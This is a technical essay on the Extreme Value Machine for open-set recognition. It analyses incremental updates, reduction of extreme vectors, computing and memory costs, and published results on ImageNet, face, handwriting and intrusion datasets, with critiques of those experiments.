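This fixes the conflict with the new class, but the ball shrinks in every direction, even away from that class. Set cover may have discarded members of the old class up to 1.36 away (with ς = 0.5) because this anchor covered them. The anchor no longer covers those more than 0.87 away, and their own balls were discarded with them. For a discarded point 1.2 away, on the side opposite the new class, the inclusion probability drops from 0.77 to 0.06, so the EVM will reject similar queries unless another extreme vector is close enough. Full retraining would have given that point its own ball, probably a large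 one, since the new class is far from it. The old class can therefore lose coverage of regions that no other class covers.

### What do the discarded points take with them?

Later fits also can't use discarded points as examples of other classes. With a fixed τ, the EVM then fills the tail with more distant points, which widens the accepted region.

Suppose the example anchor is a new point, and set cover discarded the three nearest points of other classes, at 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, in an earlier round. The five nearest that remain are at 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The fit then gives κ ≈ 13.7 and λ ≈ 1.77, and the acceptance radius at δ = 0.5 rises from 1.36 to 1.72. A query 1.6 from the anchor, on the line towards the discarded point at 2.0, gets 0.77 instead of 0.09, even though it is only 0.4 from that point. The EVM could still classify the query correctly if the extreme vector that covered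 the discarded point gives the query a higher value.

How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions. Under the power law used earlier, keeping an evenly spread quarter of the points would double the distance to the τ-th nearest point in two dimensions but increase it by only 7% in twenty. Set cover thins unevenly, though, because it tends to keep whichever of two neighbouring points is farther from other classes, so it often discards the points that would have mattered most for a tail.

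The effect on the tail was large in the ImageNet experiment. Before the last batch, the model had kept 52,489 of its 194,217 training points as extreme vectors, and the batch added 61,007 points. If τ stayed at 33,998, the tail of a new point contained about 30% of the available points of other classes. If the EVM had kept all the earlier points, the same τ would have covered only the nearest 13%.

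Reducing τ in proportion to the thinning wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the update thins only the old classes. The new batch is still complete during fitting, so the new classes influence the tails more than their share of all the data would justify.

### The ImageNet benchmark

Rudd and colleagues tested the update on Bendale and Boult's benchmark for open-world recognition. The EVM started with 50 ImageNet classes and learned 50 more at a time until it knew 200. After each step, the test contained images of all the classes learned so far and of 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 unknown classes. Rudd and colleagues replaced the hand-designed image features that Bendale and Boult had used with deep features from AlexNet, a 2012 network.

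The main competitor was NNO, which stores one mean per class. Each method used the distance that suited it better, cosine for the EVM and straight-line for NNO. With cosine distance, NNO rejected nearly every test image. A third method, an incremental classifier based on kernel density estimates, had learned fewer than 40 images after 24 hours and would have needed about 18 years to finish.

The EVM beat NNO by a wide margin in both accuracy and F1 at every step, and the gap grew as known and unknown classes were added. Rudd and colleagues attribute this to NNO's rigid model of each class. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Weibull fits from that of storing thousands of points instead of 50 to 200 class means. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a rejection threshold would have been a useful third method to compare.

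The EVM's accuracy rose as more classes were added, which Rudd and colleagues attribute to its ability to reject unknown classes. But if correct rejections count as correct answers, a classifier that rejects everything gets 80% accuracy on a test with 50 known and 200 unknown classes of equal size. Rejecting everything doesn't produce a high F1, so the EVM's lead in F1 is better evidence than its accuracy.

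### Had the network already learned the "unknown" classes?

Jafarzadeh and colleagues point out that the feature network had been trained on ImageNet 2012, and that the benchmark's known and unknown classes all came from the same 1,000 classes. The network had therefore already learned, from labelled examples, to separate the classes that the test treated as unknown. They call the evaluation "fundamentally flawed". Boult co-wrote both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

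The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about classes that are new to the network, which may overlap much more with the known ones. The ranking of the EVM and NNO may still hold, since both used the same features.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues also object that the benchmark supplied correct labels for every image of a new class, even those the system had not detected as unknown. In practice, nobody would relabel an image that the system had confidently assigned to a known class. The missed images would tend to be those most similar to known classes, so the new class would be added without the examples most useful for setting its boundary.

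Well-separated features may also have hidden a weakness of the half-distance rule. Each class extends halfway to its nearest known neighbour, which leaves no room for a new class between them. Jafarzadeh and colleagues tuned the factor of 0.5 on validation data and found that 0.45 best separated known from unknown ImageNet classes. The small change suggests that the original factor was nearly right for their features.

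### Refitting only the affected anchors

Refitting every extreme vector after every batch is wasteful, because most new points are too far away to affect most fits. Koch and colleagues avoid this by storing a third number with each extreme vector, the distance d_τ to the farthest point in its tail. The EVM computes the distance from each new point of another class to the extreme vector, and updates the tail and refits κ and λ only if that distance is below d_τ.

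As long as the EVM discards no points, this partial fitting gives exactly the same model as full retraining, because each point's Weibull fit depends only on the τ points nearest to it.

Koch and colleagues measured how often refits were needed on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept every training point as an extreme vector. The table gives the share of these points that needed a refit after each batch.

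| Tail size | Batches of 5 | Batches of 25 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 5 | 0.56% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| τ = 25 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 19.3% | 32.5% | 58.1% |
| τ = 100 | 8.9% | 33.3% | 51.6% | 72.2% | 93.0% |
| τ = 250 | 20.2% | 59.8% | 79.4% | 93.4% | 99.5% |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. If an anchor has n points of other classes around it and a new point comes from the same distribution, the chance that it falls inside the tail is about τ/n. For a batch of b points, the chance that at least one does is

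$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{n}\right)^{b}$$

With n = 5,000, this share is 0.5% for τ = 5 and b = 5, and nearly 100% for τ = 250 and b = 250. For fixed τ and b, it falls as the model grows. Partial fitting would have saved almost nothing in the ImageNet benchmark, where τ was 33,998 and each batch had more than 60,000 points. Partial fitting also works best with small batches, but Rudd and colleagues recommend larger ones to improve the fits.

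Once the EVM discards points, partial fitting and full retraining can differ. The three stored numbers don't include the other distances in the tail. If a refit takes those distances from the points still in memory, a new point of another class can enlarge an old ball. For example, suppose the example anchor was fitted before its three nearest neighbours from other classes were discarded, and a new point then arrives at 3.1. This is inside the old tail radius of 3.2, so the EVM refits the anchor. The five nearest points in memory are now at 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6, so the acceptance radius rises from 1.36 to 1.64. An implementation could prevent this by storing all τ tail distances with each extreme vector, but this would take more memory.

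### Small photographs, faces and handwriting

Koch and colleagues combined partial fitting with their weighted reduction method and tested the result on three datasets. They reported the correct classification rate (CCR) at fixed false positive rates (FPR), using the face-recognition terms for both. Partial fitting isn't meant to improve accuracy, so any gains over the ordinary EVM come mainly from the choice of which points to keep.

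In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 50 classes were known and the other 50 unknown. The system started with two classes, then received batches of 24 images that each introduced one new class and added samples of earlier ones. After all 50 known classes had been introduced, the batches continued without new classes until there had been 100 in total. Known classes that the system hadn't yet learned counted as unknown in the test, so the test changed during the first half of the experiment.

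At first, all versions of the EVM had a CCR of about 95% at an FPR of 10%. Later, the weighted method, with ten extreme vectors per class, did better than ordinary set cover at FPRs of 10% and 1%, by about 12% according to Koch and colleagues. At an FPR of 0.1%, all the methods performed similarly. With ordinary set cover, the CCR kept falling even after the last new class had arrived, which they attribute to difficulty in finding the most important points in widely spread classes.

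The weighted method sometimes did worse with 50 extreme vectors per class than with ten. Koch and colleagues suggest that keeping more old points makes the model slower to adapt. So losing old data isn't always harmful, at least when the method that selects the remaining points ignores outliers.

The CIFAR-100 features have a similar problem to those in the ImageNet benchmark. Koch and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a CIFAR-100 training split and don't say that they excluded the 50 unknown classes. If that split included those classes, the network had again learned to separate classes that were supposed to be new to it.

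The second dataset was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of public figures. The system learned the 1,680 people in ten batches of 168, and later batches included no new photographs of people from earlier ones. The weighted method kept one photograph per person and did about as well as the versions that kept more. This is a weak test of the reduction, because most of the people had only one training photograph. The features came from a network trained on two other collections of faces.

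The third dataset was historical handwriting, and the system learned its 504 known writers in nine batches of 56. The best EVM variant first clustered each writer's pages and then kept all the resulting points. It beat the ordinary EVM but only matched the open-set nearest-neighbour classifier, a simpler method that compares the query's distances to the two most similar classes and rejects the query if those distances are too close to each other. Reducing each writer to a single extreme vector did not improve the results.

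The handwriting result is in the paper's supplement, but it deserves more weight than that placement suggests. The feature network used no writer labels and was trained on a separate part of the dataset, so the writers were new to it. For these writers, Weibull fits gave no clear advantage over a ratio of two distances. One dataset with four training pages per writer isn't enough to settle the question, but the result makes the CIFAR-100 gains harder to generalise.

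### Network intrusions

New classes also appear in computer security, where attackers invent new kinds of attack. Henrydoss, Cruz and colleagues (2017) applied the EVM to this problem in *Incremental Open Set Intrusion Recognition Using Extreme Value Machine*. They tested it on KDDCUP'99, a dataset of network connections labelled as normal or as particular attacks. They compared it with the W-SVM, the earlier Weibull-based method that has no efficient way to add a class.

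The W-SVM was a reasonable baseline for this dataset. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) had tested it on individual attacks instead of broad categories, and the W-SVM did better than an SVM with a Gaussian kernel when unknown attacks were present. Its advantage grew with the penalty for misclassifying unknown attacks.

Henrydoss and colleagues found that the EVM performed much like the W-SVM, so its advantage in this study is easier updating rather than better recognition. The data date from 1999, so the results give little indication of how either method would handle modern attacks.

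### Learning new classes without labels

In all the experiments so far, people provided the labels. Jafarzadeh and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by letting the system form its own classes from the samples it had rejected. In the version built entirely on the EVM, it works as follows:

1. The EVM classifies each image and stores the features of those it rejects.
2. When it has collected more than 250 rejected images, a clustering algorithm called FINCH groups them.
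3. The system ignores clusters with fewer than about 20 images. A linear SVM also rejects clusters whose points are too spread out, since these often mix several classes.
4. The EVM learns each remaining cluster as a new class. Images that didn't make it into an accepted cluster stay in storage for the next attempt.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues also changed how the EVM is updated. When it fits a new cluster, the EVM can still use the stored features of earlier training images as points of other classes, which avoids the thinning described above but requires more memory. New clusters also get a larger distance multiplier than the original classes, because a class with 20 examples needs to generalise more from each. They regard retraining the EVM from scratch at every step as best in theory but too slow for many uses, so they accept some forgetting.

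The test used unknown classes that the network had not been trained on. All 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2012 were known, and the unknown classes came from 166 classes in ImageNet 2010 that aren't in the 2012 set. Each run mixed 2,500 images from known classes with 2,500 images from 5, 10, 25 or 50 unknown classes.

The score counts known images that the system treats as known, weighted by its accuracy on them, and unknown images that it treats as unknown or newly discovered, weighted by how well its groups match the true classes. Known images treated as unknown, or the reverse, add nothing to the score. A perfect score is 1.

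The table gives median scores over five runs, calculated on the last 1,000 images of each run. The two middle columns differ in how many good clusters from a validation run the quality check had learned from, one or five.

| Unknown classes | Never adds a class | Own clusters, check trained on one | Own clusters, check trained on five | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
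| 10 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The system got roughly 40% to 70% of the improvement from learning from its own clusters that it would have got from true labels. The quality check mattered more when there were more unknown classes with fewer images each. With 50 unknown classes, each had only 50 images, and the EVM would have accepted some of those as known, so clusters of 20 pure examples were hard to get.

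Jafarzadeh and colleagues also combined the same clustering procedure with other incremental classifiers. With 5 or 10 unknown classes, the version that used a single EVM for both original and discovered classes had the highest mean score of the seven they compared. With 50, it had the lowest, at 0.40. The highest of the seven was then 0.44, from a version that used a linear classifier for the original classes and an EVM for the discovered ones, but simpler systems without the quality check scored up to 0.49.

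Some of the scores are low because visual similarity doesn't always match human categories. In one run, the system created one class for tree trunks and another for treetops, whereas ImageNet labels trees by genus or species. The system's classes might still be useful to a robot, though not to a botanist.

### The feature network stays fixed

None of the updates described here change the network that turns images into feature vectors. If that network maps leopards and jaguars to the same points, adding more labelled jaguar images will only put new anchors where the leopard anchors already are.

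Retraining the network too would make the old extreme vectors invalid. The new network would assign different vectors to the same images, so the designer would have to recompute all the stored points from the original images and refit all the Weibull distributions. Koch and colleagues rule out retraining on small devices because fine-tuning takes too much computation. Jafarzadeh and colleagues also freeze their networks, partly to limit forgetting, and leave feature updates for future work.

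The label-free experiments indicate that the EVM's performance depends heavily on the fixed feature network. With five unknown classes and true labels for all new samples, the EVM scored 0.70 on features from a network trained with ImageNet labels and 0.33 on features from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

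## How do memory and computing time grow with the data?

Training time for the EVM grows roughly with the square of the number of training points, because each fit needs the distances from one point to all the points of other classes. Memory and prediction time grow in proportion to the number of extreme vectors. On ImageNet, that number rose slightly faster than the number of training images.

### Training, stage by stage

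The first ImageNet batch had N = 64,817 training images in 50 classes, with p = 4,096 features per image. The table shows how the work in each stage grows and how much this batch required.

| Stage | Grows in proportion to | First ImageNet batch |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to other classes | N² · p | 4.1 billion distances |
| Finding the tails | N² · log N, with sorting | 64,817 lists of about 63,500 distances |
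| Weibull fits | N · τ | 64,817 fits to 33,998 values each |
| Reduction | sum of the squared class sizes | 84 million inclusion probabilities |

Computing the 4.1 billion distances takes about 17 trillion multiplications. A program can halve this by using each distance for both of its points. A graphics processor (GPU) that does 10 trillion multiplications per second would need a couple of seconds, but the full table of distances would fill 17 GB at four bytes per number. Rudd and colleagues' published algorithm handles one class at a time, so it needs only about 330 MB at once. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* describes this stage as demanding and uses a GPU implementation for it.

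The published algorithm finds each tail by sorting all the distances from an anchor. A full sort is more work than necessary, because the Weibull fit uses only the τ smallest distances and doesn't depend on their order. A selection algorithm can find these in time proportional to N.

Rudd and colleagues say each Weibull fit is fast and takes constant time because they cap the number of iterations. That is true only if the tail size τ is fixed, since each iteration sums terms for all τ half-distances. If τ is a constant fraction of the N training points, the total fitting time also grows as N².

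Reduction compares only points of the same class, so in the first batch it involved about 2% as many pairs as the distance stage. With equal class sizes, this share falls as the number of classes rises, but it would be much larger if one class held half the data. Rudd and colleagues say the time to reduce a class is proportional to the square of its size. To achieve this, the program has to update its counts of uncovered points after each choice instead of recomputing them.

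Bisection meets a fixed budget of extreme vectors by repeating the reduction for each new value of ς, and it takes about ten rounds to narrow ς to within 0.001. The weighted method of Koch and colleagues needs only one pass. It also keeps running totals between updates, so it doesn't have to compare all the old extreme vectors with each other again when a small batch arrives.

### Why don't search trees help much?

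Rudd and colleagues suggest finding the tails with a k-d tree, which divides feature space into nested boxes so that a search can skip boxes too far away. This would cut the time for one tail from N·log N to τ·log N. The saving is large for τ = 75, but with the ImageNet setting of τ = 33,998, τ·log N is about eight times N, so a simple selection from the full list would be faster.

They also note that these trees usually require a true metric, which rules out cosine similarity. With a true metric, the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Cosine distance breaks this rule. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance is 0.29 from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but 1 from the first to the third. A search that relies on the rule could therefore skip a box that contains one of the nearest points.

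Dividing every vector by its length avoids this problem. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors is then twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. A program can therefore search with straight-line distance and convert the results.

The number of features is a harder problem. A tree that repeatedly halves 64,817 points has about 16 levels, so the path to any box splits on at most 16 of the 4,096 features. These splits don't narrow the box in the other features, so the search can rarely skip it.

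### What can run in parallel?

The EVM can fit and reduce each class separately, so the work divides easily across processors. Within a class, the distances and Weibull fits can also be computed in parallel, but the greedy selection must run step by step because each choice depends on the ones before it. The EVM package on PyPI lets the user set the number of parallel threads.

Parallel computing shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total amount of computation. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that computing class means, as NNO does, is still noticeably more efficient than fitting all the Weibull distributions.

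Choosing the settings can take longer than the final training. Rudd and colleagues tried 50 combinations on ImageNet with three-fold validation, which required training 150 models. *Large-Scale Evaluation* tried ten tail sizes and eight distance multipliers on each of nine networks, or 720 combinations. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* had made one of its three tests small so that researchers could tune settings there and reuse them on the larger two. But the best EVM settings followed no clear pattern across tests, and *Large-Scale Evaluation* concludes that every new dataset needs its own tuning.

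Much of this work is avoidable, because the distances are the same for every combination and, with a plain Weibull fit, changing the multiplier only rescales λ. Ten fits per anchor would have covered all 80 combinations for a network.

### How much work does an update save?

When the last ImageNet batch of 61,007 images arrived, the model held 52,489 extreme vectors. Fitting only the new points required computing about 6.9 billion distances. Refitting all the old extreme vectors as well would have required about 13 billion, and retraining on all 255,224 images about 65 billion.

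Updates still need more computation over time if the model keeps a steady share of its training points, since each new batch must be compared with more extreme vectors. Rudd and colleagues mention that a user could limit the size of the whole model and run the reduction only when the model exceeds the limit. This would also limit the computation for each update.

### How many extreme vectors does the model keep?

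Rudd and colleagues report the totals after each ImageNet batch, with ς = 0.5. The last column is calculated from their totals and gives the increase in extreme vectors divided by the number of new images.

| Classes learned | Training images so far | Extreme vectors | Share kept | Increase per new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64,817 | 16,309 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 129,395 | 35,213 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
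| 150 | 194,217 | 52,489 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 255,224 | 74,845 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The overall share of images kept rises only from 25% to 29%, but the change in the last batch is larger. Rudd and colleagues reran the reduction only for classes with new data, so the increase should come almost entirely from the 50 new classes, where 37% of images were kept.

One possible reason is that a fixed τ covers a smaller share of the available points as the model grows. The tails then end closer to their anchors, the balls shrink and the class needs more of them. But the third batch kept a smaller share of its images than the second, even though the tail's share had fallen again, so differences between the classes probably matter too. Four batches are too few to show whether the share of images kept would continue to rise.

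### From extreme vectors to gigabytes

With four bytes per number, 74,845 vectors of 4,096 features take up 1.2 GB. The Weibull parameters add only 0.6 MB. A linear layer for the same 200 classes, which stores one weight per feature and class, takes up 3.3 MB, so the EVM needs about 370 times as much memory. Without reduction, the EVM would need 4.2 GB.

Prediction time differs by a similar factor. The EVM computes one distance per extreme vector, so each query takes about 307 million multiplications, compared with 0.8 million for the linear layer. Limiting each class to ten extreme vectors would cut the memory to 33 MB and the multiplications to 8 million.

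On Letter, with all 26 classes in the model, the EVM kept fewer than half of the training points. The SVM models stored more support vectors than there were training points, because the same point can be a support vector for several classes. Storing such duplicates only once can save some memory and time. This helps the W-SVM less because its SVMs use different kernels, which require separate calculations even at the same point.

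Some users skip reduction. The PyPI package keeps every point unless the user sets a coverage threshold. *Large-Scale Evaluation* also left reduction off, to get the best accuracy. Its largest EVM therefore compared each query with 154,522 training images from 151 classes, about twice as many vectors as the 200-class model of Rudd and colleagues had.

### Published timings

On the ImageNet benchmark, the EVM and NNO each finished within hours, while an incremental classifier based on kernel density estimates would have needed about 18 years. This is weak evidence for the EVM's efficiency. The kernel-density method came from work on discovering rare classes, and nobody had tested it on a benchmark of this size. Rudd and colleagues limit their conclusion to the method "as implemented". NNO is a more demanding comparison, but the reported time of "a matter of hours" for both methods doesn't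 show how much their times differed.

Koch and colleagues published more detailed timings in 2022, on much smaller datasets. Their face-recognition test had 2,900 training photographs of 1,680 people, with 128 features per photograph. Partial fitting, which refits an old anchor only if a new point falls inside its tail, made training 28 times faster on average. In the last of the ten rounds, it made training nearly 40 times faster, taking 0.7 seconds instead of 27.

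Skipping unnecessary fits can't explain all of this. About a tenth of the photographs were new in the last round, and each needed a fit and distances to the other points. Even if no old anchor had needed a refit, the number of fits and distances would have fallen only about tenfold.

Almost every old anchor probably needed refitting. The tail size was 75, and if each place in a tail has a 10% chance of going to a new photograph, the chance that none does is 0.9⁷⁵, or less than 0.1%. Much of the speed-up must therefore come from other savings, such as faster software or not having to rebuild the old tails. Partial fitting alone is unlikely to give other users the same speed-up.

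The weighted reduction was 3.7 times faster than ordinary set cover on the faces and 4.2 times faster on CIFAR-100. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 3.5, from 2.1 seconds to 0.6. The ordinary method is slower because it has to repeat its work during bisection.

Koch and colleagues timed prediction on the full CIFAR-100 test set of 10,000 images. The unreduced models took 14.7 seconds, and models reduced to ten extreme vectors for each of the 50 known classes took 2.4 seconds. The training set was small too, with about 2,400 images and 1,024 features per image. Reduction cut the number of stored vectors from about 2,400 to 500, which should make prediction about five times as fast, close to the measured factor of six.

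At the speed of the unreduced models, the 200-class ImageNet model would take roughly 0.2 seconds per image, though optimised software could be much faster.

### A thousand classes

The face test had more than 1,000 classes but fewer than two photographs per class on average, so it shows little about the memory and computing time that large classes require. Two studies used an EVM with all 1,000 ImageNet 2012 classes as known classes. One was the label-free study by Jafarzadeh and colleagues, but six of its seven systems used a linear classifier for the original classes and so did not need to store extreme vectors for them.

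The second study, *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020), used EVM scores to detect when the share of unknowns in a stream of images rises. Each test stream had 4,000 images, and the share rose halfway through from 1% to between 2% and 25%. These studies show that an EVM can handle 1,000 classes, but the timings above all come from smaller models.

The ImageNet figures give an estimate of the time and memory needed at that scale. With about 1,300 images per class, 1,000 classes have 1.3 million training images and 1.7 trillion pairwise distances. The same GPU would need about 12 minutes to compute these distances with 4,096 features per image. The full distance table would take up nearly 7 TB, so the program would have to compute the distances in blocks and discard them as it goes.

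The time for the Weibull fits would depend mainly on the tail size τ. With τ = 75, one iteration across all the anchors would sum about 100 million terms. If the tail again contained half the data, an iteration would sum about 850 billion.

If the model kept 29% of the images, it would store 377,000 extreme vectors in 6.2 GB and need 1.5 billion multiplications per query. With only ten vectors per class, it would need 164 MB. Koch and colleagues tested the ten-vector limit on classes with about 50 training images each and left larger datasets to future work.

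## How accurate is it, and with which features and distances?

On a small dataset of letters, the EVM is about as accurate as the W-SVM, the earlier Weibull-based method, and uses a much smaller model. On deep features, its accuracy depends mostly on the network that produces them. Simpler classifiers often do as well or better with the same features.

### The Letter test

Rudd and colleagues tested the EVM on the Letter dataset, which has 16 hand-designed features. In each of 20 trials, they trained it on 15 random letters and tested it on those and up to 11 others. They then averaged the F1 scores.

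The W-SVM scored slightly higher than the EVM. A set of ordinary SVMs with scores converted to probabilities and a nearest-neighbour classifier whose confidence falls with distance both fell behind quickly as the number of unknown letters grew. When both had learned all 26 letters, the EVM stored about a tenth as many points as the W-SVM.

Part of every method's decline comes from how F1 is calculated. If all letters are equally common, a classifier that labels 96% of known letters correctly and never rejects anything has an F1 of 0.96 with no unknown letters and 0.70 with all 11. A method therefore has to score well above 0.70 with all 11 to show that its rejections help.

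The rejection threshold is a bigger problem, because the formula for δ depends on how many letters in the test are unknown. Also, an inclusion probability of 0.07 doesn't mean the same as a W-SVM probability of 0.07, so the formula may suit one method better than another. The F1 scores don't show which method would score highest if each had its own best threshold.

Rudd and colleagues compared the EVM with a nearest-neighbour classifier only on the Letter dataset. Jafarzadeh and colleagues later left nearest-neighbour classifiers out of their experiments, on the grounds that the EVM had already outperformed them at image classification. The Letter result is weak evidence that the EVM would also do better on deep features, especially since Koch and colleagues found that an open-set nearest-neighbour classifier matched the best EVM variant on historical handwriting.

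### Straight-line or cosine distance?

Rudd and colleagues switched from straight-line distance to cosine distance on ImageNet because the results were poor, and they report no scores for straight-line distance. They cite earlier research that found it unsuitable for comparing the deep features of individual samples. They suspect that it worked for NNO because NNO compares samples with class means.

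Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, which may explain the improvement. Suppose two photographs of the same dog breed give vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 50 and 100. The straight-line distance between them is 50. A photograph from another class could give a vector of length 50 at 60 degrees to the shorter one, and the straight-line distance between those two is also 50. Cosine distance is 0 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

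If all the vectors have length 1, however, the two distances lead to almost the same model. A straight-line distance e then corresponds to a cosine distance of e²/2, so both measures pick the same τ neighbours. If a Weibull fit to the straight-line distances gives κ and λ, a fit to the cosine distances gives κ/2 and λ²/2. The inclusion probability doesn't change:

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{e^2/2}{\lambda^2/2}\right)^{\kappa/2}\right) = \exp\left(-(e/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

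The meaning of the multiplier does change. Halving the cosine distance, e²/2, is the same as multiplying the straight-line distance, e, by √0.5, or about 0.71. In general, a multiplier α on cosine distance gives the same model as √α on straight-line distance. The table shows where the margin falls between two vectors 60 degrees apart, with the halfway direction at 30 degrees.

| Multiplier on cosine distance | Equivalent on straight-line distance | Margin, in degrees from the anchor |
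|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 41 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 49 |

So with cosine distance, the usual factor of one half puts the margin well past halfway. Poor results with straight-line distance could come from differences in vector length, from the narrower margin, or from both. Rudd and colleagues mention normalising their data but don't say how. Testing straight-line distance on vectors of equal length with several multipliers would have separated the two explanations. (The equivalence is exact only for a plain Weibull fit, without the shifts that some software applies first.)

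### Recognising faces among strangers

Günther and colleagues tested the EVM on Labeled Faces in the Wild. They took 4,096 features per photograph from a late layer of the VGG face network, and grouped the people by how many photographs the collection has of each.

| Group | People | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (more than three photographs) | 602 | 3 each | the rest, from 1 to 527 each |
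| Negative (two or three) | 1,070 | 1 each | the rest, 1,334 in total |
| Unknown (one) | 4,069 | none | 1 each |

One passage in the paper gives 4,096 unknown people, but 4,069 matches the stated number of test photographs.

They compared three methods:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the query with the stored photographs of each known person and applies one threshold to everybody. It makes no use of the negatives.
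- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** first learns a projection that brings photographs of the same person together and moves different people apart. It treats all the negatives as one extra class. The projection reduced the features to 256 numbers, which the method then compared by cosine similarity.
- **The EVM** uses cosine distance, the multiplier α = 0.7 and a tail of τ = 500, about a sixth of the other people's photographs, negatives included.

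Each method had two versions. One compared the query with each of a person's three photographs and took the best score, and the other used the average of the photographs' feature vectors. The EVM kept all its anchors in this experiment.

When the test included no strangers, the methods correctly identified up to 96% of photographs, and their accuracy differed only slightly. The table compares the EVM with the other two methods.

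| Photographs in the test | EVM against cosine similarity | EVM against LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Known people only | slightly better | better |
| Known and negative people | better, especially at low false alarm rates | about equal |
| Known and unknown people | better at almost every false alarm rate | better at low rates, worse at higher ones |

The false alarm rate is the FPR defined in the opening section, and the identification rate is the CCR. Günther and colleagues show most of these rates only as curves. The one result they state as a number is for the EVM, which identified about 60% of photographs of known people at a false alarm rate of 1%. They give no matching figure for cosine similarity, so the size of the gain isn't clear from the text.

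Even a 60% detection rate would be poor in the example of an airport camera that checks passengers against a list of criminals. At 100 passengers a minute, the camera would raise about one false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the criminals who passed.

The comparison between the EVM and LDA is uncertain at the lowest false alarm rates. A rate of 0.1% allows only about four of the 4,069 unknown photographs to be mistaken for known people, and Günther and colleagues warn that the EVM's advantage there may be less significant than it looks. The test also favours LDA, because its projection was trained on the same people it was later used to recognise.

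Averaging a person's three photographs worked better for the EVM when the test contained only known people, or known people and negatives, but keeping all three worked better when the test included unknown people. Günther and colleagues suggest that a more detailed model of each person is more robust against people not in the training data.

### What did the Weibull fit add to cosine similarity?

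Much of the gain may come from giving each person a separate boundary. Suppose the closest photograph of anyone else is at a cosine distance of 0.3 from Anna's photographs and 0.6 from Ben's. A single cut-off for both must be below 0.3 to avoid identifying other people as Anna, so it would reject a new photograph of Ben at a distance of 0.4 from his others. The EVM can accept that photograph without widening Anna's boundary.

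The study's verification results support this explanation. In verification, where the system only decides whether a photograph shows a particular person, cosine similarity did worse than both the EVM and LDA. Günther and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of distances varying from person to person, which the EVM and LDA both correct for.

A separate boundary for each person doesn't require a Weibull distribution. Z-norm, a method from speaker recognition, adjusts each person's scores using the mean and standard deviation of their scores against other people. Günther and colleagues describe parts of the EVM as an improved version of Z-norm, but leave a comparison to future work. The EVM also learned from 1,070 negatives that the cosine method never used, and its α and τ were chosen using results on the test data. So the study shows that the whole EVM procedure beats an unadjusted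 threshold on these faces, but not how much the Weibull curve contributes.

### Features learned without labels

A network trained with labels learns to separate the labelled classes, but its features for unfamiliar classes may overlap with theirs. *Self-Supervised Features Improve Open-World Learning* (Dhamija, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses self-supervised features, which a network learns from images without labels.

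Their first experiment had no unknown classes. The EVM started with 50 ImageNet classes and learned another 50 in steps. With ten new classes per step, its average accuracy was 62% on features from MoCo v1, the weakest of the six self-supervised methods they tried, and 78% on features from SwAV, the strongest. They tuned the EVM separately for each set of features but otherwise kept the classifier the same, so better features raised its accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

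The best multipliers were between 0.6 and 0.8, perhaps because wide boundaries do less harm when there is nothing to reject. The choice mattered more than in the face study. On SwAV features, 0.7 gave 78%, while 0.6 gave 73% and 0.8 gave 74%.

The Weibull fits also needed enough other classes. Leaving the old classes out of the tails cut accuracy from 68% to 61% when new classes arrived two at a time, but made almost no difference when they arrived ten at a time.

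On SwAV features, the EVM did better than PODNet, the best incremental learning method at the time, which scored 75.5% with ten classes per step. However, the SwAV network had already trained on unlabelled images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A small two-layer neural network on the same features did better still, scoring about 84% however many classes arrived at once, while the EVM fell to 64.5% when they arrived one at a time. Unlike the EVM, though, the small network has to retrain at every step.

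Dhamija and colleagues then added unknown classes. The table gives the percentage of known samples that each classifier labelled correctly when its threshold rejected 50% or 80% of unknown samples. The features came from the self-supervised method MoCo v2, trained on three different image collections. Each step introduced five classes.

| Images used to train the features | EVM, 50% rejected | Small network, 50% rejected | EVM, 80% rejected | Small network, 80% rejected |
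|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.8 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 52.1 |
| OpenImages | 44.4 | 56.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| Places | 36.6 | 54.7 | 24.5 | 38.1 |

Changing the features changed the EVM's result by more than 30 points, while switching to a different classifier made a difference of 3 to 18 points. The EVM performed best only with ImageNet features and strict rejection. The feature network in that case had also trained on unlabelled images of the "unknown" classes, so the OpenImages and Places rows are a better guide to how the EVM would handle objects that are new to the feature network. In both of those rows, the small network used as a classifier performed best.

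### Changing one part at a time

The label-free study by Jafarzadeh and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because some of its systems differ in only one component.

With the features unchanged, replacing the EVM with a linear classifier for the 1,000 known classes raised the score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.035 to 0.041. For detecting unknowns, a threshold on the linear classifier's softmax probability beat a threshold on the EVM's inclusion probability in 27 of 28 comparisons. The average difference was only about 0.01, and the comparisons reused the same test streams, so they aren't 28 independent results. The EVM beat the energy score, another way to detect unknowns from a network's outputs, in 26 of 28 comparisons.

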